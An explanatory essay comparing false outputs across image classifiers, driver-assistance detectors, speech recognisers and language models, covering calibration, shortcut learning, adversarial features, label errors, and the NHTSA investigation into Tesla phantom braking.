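# Do false outputs in perception and in text generation share a failure mechanism?

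## Four kinds of false output, and what sharing a mechanism would mean

Artificial intelligence systems sometimes report an object that is not there or state something false as fact. Such false outputs occur in systems that perceive (image classifiers, driver-assistance systems, speech recognisers) and in systems that write, mainly the language models behind chatbots. Engineers and journalists now call nearly all of them "hallucinations", and some researchers and safety experts argue that cars and chatbots fail for the same reasons. The shared word is weak evidence for that, because people name things by resemblance before they know the causes.

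An image classifier can label a photograph of a cat "dog", and a car can brake on an empty road because its software has reported an obstacle. A speech recogniser can turn noise into a sentence. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) fed 301,317 recordings without speech to OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, which returned words for 40.3% of them, often "thanks for watching". A language model can invent a birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth, to be given only if known. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

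### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and scores every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Unless the list includes "none of these", the classifier will assign one of its labels to any picture, even one of television static. Its typical false output is a misclassification, the wrong label from the list.

A detector takes in camera images, often with radar or laser measurements of distance, and returns a list of objects, each with a position, a label and a score. If the road is empty, the list should be too. A false detection is an entry that matches no real object, and a missed detection is a real object missing from the list. The detector passes its list to other software, which plans the car's motion and controls the brakes.

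Whisper's encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into arrays of numbers that summarise it. Its decoder then produces the transcript one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those numbers and the text so far. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. The decoder can return an empty transcript, which is the only correct output for a recording of a silent room, but it hardly ever does. Zolkepli tested three OpenAI versions of Whisper on 42 such clips, and all three produced at least a full stop every time. A transcribed word with no counterpart in the speech is called an insertion.

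A chatbot's language model works much like that decoder with no sound to attend to. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, then a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can output "I don't know", but this process handles that string of tokens no differently from "03-07". A confabulation is a false statement that the model makes confidently instead.

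So three of the four systems can in some sense answer "nothing", but in different ways. A typical detector returns nothing when no candidate object scores high enough. In a recogniser or a language model, the network itself must learn when to produce silence or an admission of ignorance.

### Loss, confidence and thresholds

All four systems learn from examples. During training, the network processes an example with a known answer, a formula called the training loss expresses the mismatch between its output and that answer as a number, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal values to reduce the loss slightly. This repeats many times. When the task is to choose among labels or tokens, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Detectors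 need a further term for the position of each object. For a language model in its first stage of training, called pretraining, the "right answer" is whichever token came next in the training text, whether or not the text was true.

The probability a system attaches to an output is its confidence. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Training to minimise cross-entropy pushes a system towards calibration, because average loss is lowest when the probabilities match real frequencies. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of their analysis, cites measurements in which pretrained language models are calibrated in related senses.

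A calibrated system can still be unreliable. Calibration requires that when the system is 80% confident, it is wrong one time in five. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the best a calibrated model can do is spread its probability over the days of the year, about 0.3% each. If it then outputs a date, the date is almost certainly wrong, but a reader who sees only "03-07" can't tell how low the model's confidence was.

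A threshold is the confidence above which a system reports, answers or acts, and below which it abstains. The best threshold depends on how serious the errors are. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Answering with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which beats abstaining only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. With no penalty it is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. A car's designers face the same trade-off, with more serious consequences on both sides, since a lower threshold means the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes unnecessarily more often.

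### How the word "hallucination" spread

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) summarises the psychological definition of a hallucination as an involuntary experience that resembles perception and is as vivid, but arises without any outside stimulus. Computer vision researchers borrowed the word to describe something desirable.

*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes a method for enlarging the tiny, blurred faces in surveillance footage. Many sharp images shrink down to the same blurred one, so the blurred image alone doesn't determine which is right. The method picks the sharp image that maximises the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability of the blurred image given the sharp one, which measures fit to the evidence, meaning what the present input shows. The second is the prior, the probability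 that the system assigns to the sharp image from its training, before it receives the input. Baker and Kanade built their prior from photographs of faces. For each point in the new image, the algorithm finds the training face whose coarse detail around that point matches best and borrows its fine detail, in the form of brightness gradients. They wrote that the added pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated".

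The method worked well on faces. From three slightly shifted copies of a face image 12 pixels wide and 16 high, it restored eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. Baker and Kanade also tried it on pictures that were not faces. It did about as well as ordinary interpolation on random images, and worse on a miscellaneous set of mostly outdoor scenes. They acknowledged that the process adds no new information about the person in the picture. Whether the result counts as restoration or invention depends on whether the prior suits the input, and the algorithm runs the same way in both cases.

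"Hallucination" became a term of criticism in machine translation. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a survey of definitions, quotes Koehn and Knowles on translations that were "fluent but irrelevant". In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace the word's spread to summarisation, where researchers applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Image captioning researchers used it for objects that a caption mentioned but the picture did not contain. Chatbots often have no source document, and for them the word came to mean factual error. These senses can conflict, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. A model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that a fictional character has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call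 that reply a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might call it correct.

Research on driving adopted the term "hallucination" late. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) borrows it by analogy with language models and defines it by its effects, as a distortion in the information that perception software delivers to the software controlling the car. In one example, an insect lands on a rear camera and the reconstructed view around the car contains a giant fly. The definition deliberately leaves out the internal cause. It is also very broad, with six types that include phantom objects, missed detections and delays, so a word that once meant invented detail now also covers a car that the system failed to report.

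Not everyone likes the term "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues use it but note that the error differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that some writers prefer its title word, a psychiatric term for unwittingly filling gaps in memory, because it does not suggest that a language model has sensations, carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and implies no intent to deceive. *AI Hallucinations* favours "fact fabrication", also to avoid stigma. Barański and colleagues would use "confabulation" for most chatbot falsehoods and "hallucination" for false perception of an input, as in vision, speech recognition and translation.

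That division is sensible, but some of Barański and colleagues' own data don't fit it neatly. One of the phrases they collected is "subtitles by the amara org community", which sounds like nothing in a recording of traffic. They trace such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcriptions. The failure is one of perception because the output misreports an input, but the words came from the prior, as they do when a language model invents a birthday.

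Liu and colleagues propose a definition that covers every case. They count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference, which can be a document, an image or the world. This definition is useful for comparing benchmarks, but it doesn't settle whether false outputs share a mechanism, because two outputs can meet it for entirely different reasons.

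### Three levels and a test

Much of the disagreement about whether these failures share a cause comes from people answering different questions. Two failures can be the same at any of three levels.

The statistical cause is the most abstract of these. It produces errors because of the data and the training objective, regardless of the network's internal structure. For example, no network could learn a birthday missing from its training data, because other people's birthdays contain no pattern that reveals it. Kalai and colleagues stress that their analysis assumes neither next-word prediction nor any particular architecture.

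The next level down is the learned computation, the parts and steps inside a trained network that produce the output. Two networks can face the same statistical problem and go wrong through different internal steps. Researchers study this level by altering or disabling part of a network and checking whether the false output changes.

Another level is the system effect, which is what happens once other components and people act on the output. Nascimento and colleagues studied this level by simulating 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights, with a fault injected in roughly half of them. Phantom objects and missed detections each significantly raised the odds of a collision. These errors are opposites, and no one would look for a single flaw in the detector behind both, but a safety engineer deciding how much margin a car needs would group them together.

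Two failures share a mechanism at a given level if the same conditions predict both and the same intervention changes both. This test has to be applied separately at each level.

Each half of the test can be passed too easily. Conditions always match if they are described loosely enough; "the input was unusual" fits almost any failure of any machine. The conditions have to distinguish inputs that will cause failures from those that will not. Interventions can also be too blunt. A recogniser that never emits a word makes no insertions, and, as Zolkepli points out, such a model would score perfectly on every recording without speech and be useless. Silencing a chatbot would likewise stop its confabulations, but nobody would infer a common mechanism from that. An informative intervention removes the false outputs and keeps the correct ones.

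### Two fevers

Medicine had this problem with fevers over about two centuries. Malaria and typhoid both cause high fever and can look much alike. During the American Civil War, the army surgeon Joseph Woodward defined a hybrid, "typhomalarial fever", and according to Kiple (1993), in *Typhomalarial Fever*, doctors found the category useful for the rest of the century. Medical authorities no longer recognise it. The physician William Osler said that it existed "in the minds of doctors but not in the bodies of patients". In *The Differential Diagnosis between Malarial and Typhoid Fevers*, Jenkins told Michigan's doctors in 1897 that the deaths their health boards listed as malarial were usually due to typhoid.

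Malaria and typhoid fail the test at the level of infection. Mosquitoes spread malaria, while typhoid comes from contaminated food and water, so different conditions predict them. Quinine treats malaria but not typhoid. The James Lind Library's *Part 1*, a history of quinine and the bark it comes from, describes how doctors used this difference to separate fevers that responded from those that did not, decades before anyone had seen the malaria parasite. Response to quinine also helped to group some of the at least 128 fevers recorded by one eighteenth-century author into a single disease.

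The two diseases do share a mechanism at the level of the symptom, though. Paracetamol lowers the temperature in both because both diseases act on the body's own temperature control. Someone who knew only about paracetamol could correctly conclude that the fevers share a mechanism and still be badly wrong about the germs that cause them.

A striking treatment result can mislead if the comparison is poor. In 1789 Robert Robertson reported that 1 of 216 sailors with "ship fever" died after taking the bark, against 19 of 296 given antimony and other remedies. But the fever was probably typhus, and the Lind Library's historians think it more likely that the antimony was poisoning people than that the bark was helping.

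*The Non-Malarial Fevers of the Tropics* (1901), an article in the journal *The Hospital*, described two harms of lumping the fevers together. Patients without malaria lost time on quinine, which could not help them. Quinine, which did cure malaria, also came under undeserved suspicion because doctors kept giving it for other diseases.

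## Image classifiers that are confidently wrong

The image classifier is the simplest of the four systems, and its errors are the easiest to analyze. Researchers have identified at least four causes of misclassification, and fixing one often does little to fix the others. So even among image classifiers, misclassification covers several different failures.

### From pixels to a percentage

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds the products in many combinations and passes the results on. Many networks also replace every negative number with zero between layers, a step called ReLU. The last layer produces one score for each label. ImageNet-1k, the standard image collection for training and testing such networks, has 1,000 labels, including "barbershop"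 and "Saharan horned viper".

A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, label *k* gets

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …)

Suppose a classifier with three labels scores a picture 8 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". The exponentials of these scores are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, so "cat" gets 2,981 out of 2,991, or 99.7%.

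If we give the same classifier a picture of a teapot, the three probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so one of the animals must get at least a third. It can easily get far more, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, not on how high or low they are. Scores of 0, −6 and −7 might mean that the picture doesn't look much like any of the three animals, but they still give "cat" a probability of 99.7%.

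Engineers can adjust the percentage by dividing every score by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. With a temperature of 4, the scores 8, 2 and 1 become 2, 0.5 and 0.25, and the confidence in "cat" drops to about 72%. The answer is still "cat" because dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the scores, so it can't change which answers are right. Mattei and Loureiro (*The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026) prove that no other method that recalculates the scores as weighted sums plus constants has this property.

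In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) grouped a network's answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. For a 110-layer network tested on small pictures from 100 classes, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points. Applying a single temperature, chosen on separate labelled pictures, cut the gap to 1.3 points without changing the number of mistakes.

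That gap is a little surprising, since training on cross-entropy is supposed to push a system towards calibration. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network labels nearly every training picture correctly, training continues to lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. During one stage of a training run, errors on the test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy on those pictures got worse because the network became worse at estimating its chances of being right.

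### Cues that happen to go with the label

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

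They call a rule like this a shortcut, meaning that it works on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures but fails on pictures that differ systematically. A rule about position gets every training example right, just as the intended rule about shape does, so the cause is partly statistical. But the network's architecture also helped determine which rule it learned. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

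The same thing happens with real pictures. Some classifiers recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. One system appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which let it guess fairly well based on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

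Researchers still disagree about how much image classifiers rely on texture. An experiment that Geirhos also led, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified the images by shape, while the networks mostly used texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that a forced choice between two cues is the wrong test, and instead measures how much accuracy falls when texture, shape or colour is suppressed. According to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network favours when they conflict, but not how much it depends on that cue in ordinary recognition. That seems right, and it limits what can be concluded about the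 networks in general. Conflicts between cues still matter a great deal for false outputs, though, such as the conflict between the animal and the background in a picture of a cow on a beach.

Geirhos and colleagues propose shortcuts as a common cause of failures across machine learning, including in language. Their example is BERT, an early language model, which picked the correct argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not". This is good evidence that image classifiers and text classifiers fail in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because BERT chose between given options instead of writing text.

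### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such errors come from patterns that really predict the label. Many researchers had for years treated the errors as glitches.

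They define these terms for a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any number *f*(*x*) computed from the picture *x*, such as a measure of how furry it looks. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training selects only for usefulness, so a network will learn both robust and non-robust features.

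To test this, the researchers took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose a new label at random, say "cat". They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set would be clear pictures with nonsensical labels. The researchers trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

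A network trained on the altered pictures and their new labels classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. If the alterations were meaningless, it should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. In a harsher variant, the new label depended on the old one, so that all dogs might become cats. Everything visible in the pictures then pointed to the wrong answer, but the new networks still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

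The invisible patterns therefore carry real information about ordinary cats and dogs, and a network that uses them gains accuracy. The attack works by reversing them. A picture altered to fool one network often fools another because both have learned similar features from similar data. As a further check, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on that set produced a fairly resistant network.

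This can't be the full explanation, as they acknowledge, because another researcher had already constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one network's particular weights. "Invisible" is also a bit too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial picture and beat chance on most of the pictures.

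### Far from the training data

Shortcuts and non-robust features explain why a network picks the wrong label, but not why it is confident about a picture unlike anything in its training set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found that the network's arithmetic is one reason for this confidence.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the pixel values. Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by a larger and larger factor moves the input across some of the boundaries between regions, but there are only finitely many, so the input eventually stays in one region. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels have exactly the same rate, one label's score eventually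 exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. With two labels, a margin of 1 gives a confidence of 73% and a margin of 10 gives 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost any starting picture the confidence approaches 100%. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because if the scores are divided by 4, a factor about four times as large still produces the same confidence.

They point out that the theorem does not directly cover real pictures, because pixel values have a maximum. The evidence about real pictures comes from experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, and its average confidence on normal test pictures was 94.9%. The average was 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. When they adjusted the noise to raise the confidence, the average reached 100%.

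They then changed the training so that half of each batch was noise pictures, altered to be as misleading as possible, and the loss penalised any confidence on them. Average confidence fell to 10.0% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26.3% on house numbers. The error rate on normal pictures barely changed (8.4%, against 8.9% before). But average confidence was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a collection of ordinary objects and animals from other classes. The fix hardly helped with photographs of unfamiliar objects, which a classifier is more likely to receive than pictures that look nothing like them.

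Not every kind of classifier has to be highly confident on inputs far from its training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network whose scores depend on distance to the training examples spreads its confidence almost evenly across the classes when an input is far from all of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably built extra class, roughly "none of these", also prevents the problem. So this cause lies in the architecture, unlike the statistical causes that Kalai and colleagues analyse. Their theorem is about multiple-choice questions but also covers classifiers.

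### When the label is wrong

Some of the errors attributed to a classifier are mistakes in the dataset's labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven people to relabel all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one class, so a single label was often arbitrary. One picture labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake, which the team identified by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The original label was typically the search query that had turned up the picture.

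Test sets other than ImageNet also contain wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that ten widely used test sets had at least 3.3% wrong labels on average.

Wrong labels are especially common among the pictures that seem hardest to classify. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation set and found 1,892 pictures for which every classifier's answer disagreed with the label. Among those with a settled new annotation, 61% had a wrong original label. For 71%, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised. Studying a classifier's most persistent failures therefore mostly reveals how people label photographs rather than how networks go wrong.

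Networks can also learn errors from bad labels. Volkov and colleagues did not check the training set, but their accuracy figures are some evidence of this. Correcting the labels raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model that describes images in text, by 5.1 percentage points, but raised the score of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, by only 0.05 points. EVA-02 gave a correct answer on about a third of the pictures whose original label was wrong. Since its overall score hardly changed, it must have given the original, mistaken label at least about as often. Some of those errors will be because certain pictures, such as those of a sidewinder, confuse both networks and people. The classifier probably learned the rest from the habits of the people who labelled its training pictures.

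### Newer networks on unfamiliar pictures

Most of these experiments used networks that are now old, and one of the classic findings has partly reversed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On familiar pictures, the newer networks were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt got 86.2% of ImageNet right with an average calibration gap of 9.4 points, while an older network that got 81.8% right had a gap of 3.8 points.

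Distribution shift, a difference between the pictures seen in use and those seen in training, still made all the networks more confident relative to their accuracy. For the newer ones, this partly cancelled their initial underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers collected afresh, their calibration gap shrank by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while for the older networks it grew by 1.6 to 5.1. The improvement looks more like two errors offsetting each other than an ability to recognise unfamiliar pictures. The results for temperature scaling support this reading. When tuned on familiar pictures, it removed the underconfidence, but it then left EVA's calibration on heavily corrupted pictures up to 3.4 points worse than without scaling. The pattern did not carry over to medical images, where both older and newer convolutional networks were better calibrated than those built on transformers,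 the architecture that language models use.

Distribution shift still lowers accuracy too. Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet's toys, drawings and other stylised versions of objects was lower than on all single-label pictures, by 9.8 points for the classifier EfficientNetV2, 4.2 for EVA-02 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on much milder, everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that these edits changed the models' internal representations of a picture enough to reduce classification accuracy. Some of the measured drop in such tests can come from the labels, however. ImageNet-trained networks score 11% to 14% lower on ImageNet-V2, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition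 Benchmarking* (2024) attributes some of that drop to pictures with several valid labels, only one of which counts as correct.

Pictures of things outside the label list remain a serious weakness for image classifiers. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,597 validation pictures to which the relabelling had assigned no class. They found a listed object in 962 and could not agree on 980. The other 655 showed something identifiable that none of the 1,000 labels covers, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet's labellers had labelled "electric ray".

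They then tested whether they could use a network's internal numbers to detect that these pictures didn't belong. They tried eight classifiers, each with 21 methods for scoring how familiar a picture is, and set each threshold so that 95% of the pictures with a valid label passed. The best combination of classifier and method let through 64.4% of the 655 pictures that didn't belong. An older network, ResNet-50, let through 80.2% at best. They also tested models trained to match pictures with text, and nothing they tried got below 51%.

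This test is deliberately hard, because every picture in it had already fooled the people who built ImageNet, and more than half show close relatives of a listed class. On another recent test of unknown classes, the best classifier's failure rate was less than a third as high. But a classifier of animals or machine parts will meet close relatives in practice. Any rule for abstaining needs a number that separates the barb from the ray, and these networks don't reliably produce one. Broader training doesn't solve the problem everywhere either. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that methods based on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, did badly on specialised industrial images in a test that involved sorting almonds.

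### One picture, one label

A classifier runs once per picture and returns its top label. Changing the softmax temperature changes the percentage attached to that label, but not the label itself. A language model applies softmax for every token, and each token feeds into the next. A chatbot's software often draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the temperature can change the text itself, and one unlucky draw can affect the rest of the answer.

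A classifier that mistakes a barb for an electric ray can't build on the mistake, because it doesn't take its answer as input or produce anything after it. The mistake may still mislead a person or affect other software, such as a car's brake control. However little evidence the picture contains, the classifier can only return a name from a preset list and a confidence score, so it can't make up a species, describe the fish's habitat or cite a book about it.

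## Unexplained braking by driver-assistance systems

In a car, software can act on a detector's mistakes. Drivers speak of "phantom braking" when a driver-assistance system slows the car sharply for no reason they can see. The cause can be a false detection, as the name suggests, in which the system reports an object that isn't there. Sensor faults, map errors and wrong predictions about real road users can also make a car brake this way, and the public record of actual cases rarely shows which cause was responsible.

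### From camera to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph and a bridge casts a dark band of shadow across the road 100 metres ahead. The camera correctly records a dark shape. The detector then scores every candidate object in the image. If it gives the shadow a score of 0.6 for "vehicle" and the threshold is 0.5, it falsely reports a stationary vehicle. The car will then brake even if every later stage works as designed.

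Tracking software compares the lists from successive video frames to work out which entries are the same object and how it is moving. At 36 frames a second, a stationary vehicle should get 0.87 metres closer with each frame. The shadow does too, because it lies still on the road, so its motion doesn't distinguish it from a stationary vehicle.

Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, if the car has any. A shadow reflects no radio waves, so a radar would detect nothing at that spot. If the software requires both sensors to agree, it will reject the shadow, but it will also reject any real obstacle that one of them misses. If it accepts a detection from either sensor alone, adding a radar removes none of the camera's false detections and adds some of the radar's own.

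Prediction software estimates where each object will go next. A stationary vehicle will presumably stay put, so the car will reach it in about 3.2 seconds. The planner, which chooses the car's speed and path, compares the penalties for braking and for a collision. Stopping within 100 metres takes a deceleration of about 4.9 m/s², half the acceleration of gravity, so the planner commands hard braking. A second or two later, the car is closer and the shadow looks less like a vehicle. Its score drops below the threshold and the braking ends. By then the car has lost between 11 and 22 mph.

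Some newer systems replace several of these separate stages with a single large network, which makes it harder to tell where an error arose.

### When the detector is not to blame

A phantom object can also arise before any learned model processes the data. A radar finds distance by timing an echo. A pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has travelled 120 metres, so the object should be 60 metres away. But if the echo bounced off a guard rail on the way back, it has travelled further than the direct route and arrives from the direction of the rail. The radar then places an object where there is none, even though the timing was accurate. Many car radars also measure height poorly, so an echo from a sign above the road can resemble one from a stopped car.

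Cameras have physical faults too. According to the *UNC Duke AV supplemental report* (2023), direct sun can saturate a camera's pixels, making objects in the scene harder to tell apart. This seems more likely to hide a real object than to create a false one, though a detector might also mistake the edge of a patch of glare for an object. Dirt on the lens leaves the same blot in every frame. Because the blot never grows, tracking software may treat it as an object at a constant distance, which gives the car less reason to brake than an object it is approaching.

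A map error can make a car brake even when the car detects no object. If the map gives a motorway the speed limit of a side road running beneath it, the car may slow from 70 to 40 mph with every sensor and network working correctly. To the driver, this would feel much like braking for a shadow.

In other cases the software correctly detects a real object, and the error lies in predicting what the object will do or in planning the car's response, so a better detector would not help. For example, a car may brake hard for a cyclist waiting at the kerb because its software wrongly predicts that the cyclist will ride out, or because its planner brakes too readily when a prediction is uncertain.

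A detector can leave an unfamiliar object out of its detections, but it may also label the object a vehicle. It learns what counts as background from its training images, and a strange shape may resemble a vehicle more than anything in those backgrounds. Classifiers have trouble with objects outside their label list, which gives reason to expect this error, and the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues analysed could affect the part of a detector that scores labels. If a detector labels a mattress on the road "vehicle", the label is wrong, but braking may be right because the mattress is a real obstacle. A test that counted only wrong labels would treat this error the same as one that caused braking for a shadow.

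### One error in 100,000 frames

A detector that is almost never wrong about a single frame can still make frequent errors because it processes so many frames. A camera taking 36 frames a second takes 129,600 in an hour. With one false detection per 100,000 frames, the detector would report an object that isn't there about 1.3 times an hour, and few people would accept a car that braked each time.

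An obvious remedy is to act only on objects that appear in three frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of a false detection in all three frames would be (1/100,000)³, or 10⁻¹⁵. The system would then act on a false detection about once in 7.7 billion hours of driving, or about once every 30 years across a fleet of 695,000 cars each driven for an hour a day. Waiting for two more frames would delay braking by only 56 milliseconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels 1.7 metres.

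But errors in successive frames are correlated, because the same network is processing nearly the same scene. Whatever made a shadow look like a vehicle in one frame will probably do so in the next. A shadow 100 metres ahead stays in view for about three seconds, or 115 frames. Suppose that 99% of false detections are momentary and 1% have a persistent cause. The three-frame rule removes the 99% and leaves one phantom every 77 hours. The fleet of 695,000 cars would then have about 9,000 phantoms a day instead of one in 30 years.

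The rates in this example are invented, but filtering over time always removes random errors more effectively than persistent ones. In their simulations, Nascimento and colleagues found that false outputs did more harm to safety the longer they lasted. A longer filter would remove more shadows, but if the car waited a full second before braking, it would travel 31 metres towards a real stopped car. A second type of sensor, such as radar, can help with errors that extra frames don't remove, because a radar's errors mostly have different causes from a camera's.

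### The Tesla investigation

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into phantom braking in Teslas (PE22002) on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without a recall. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It concerned braking while adaptive cruise control was on, either by itself or as part of Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

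NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports to Tesla. Without duplicates, the total is about 25,900 incidents, or one for every 27 cars. None involved a crash, an injury or a death.

In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or steer out of their lanes. Many complaints described sunny weather and shadows on fast roads.

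Normal following distances help explain the absence of crashes. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds is braking at about a third of the acceleration of gravity. A following driver who doesn't react in that time gets about 7 metres closer. At 70 mph, the recommended two-second gap is about 63 metres, so about 56 metres would remain. A driver following at 10 metres would have only about 3 metres left. NHTSA concluded that the slowdowns had not closed the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision.

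The complaints about shadows suggest that the camera-based software was at fault in at least some cases. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings likens such failures to those of chatbots. She writes that a self-driving car can behave very differently on the same road at different times of day, possibly because of the sun's angle. But the Tesla complaints come only from drives on which something went wrong. Fast roads often have shadows on sunny days, and NHTSA doesn't report how often the cars passed over similar shadows without braking. Without that figure, the complaints can't show that shadows predict the failure.

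The timing supports the same explanation. In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone, and the trend in complaints to NHTSA began that November. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the switch. If the switch did cause more braking, it could have done so in at least two ways. The system may have stopped checking shadows against the radar, or the new camera software may have been less mature. Improving the camera software could fix the second problem without restoring the radar.

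Tesla released two firmware updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected slowing. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026. The updates may well have contributed to the decline, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake unexpectedly. NHTSA had received 314 complaints by the day it opened the case, and nearly three-quarters of the eventual total arrived afterwards, around or after the time of the first update. The agency noted that complaints coincided with publicity, including news coverage and the opening of the investigation. Some drivers may also have got used to the braking or stopped using the feature.

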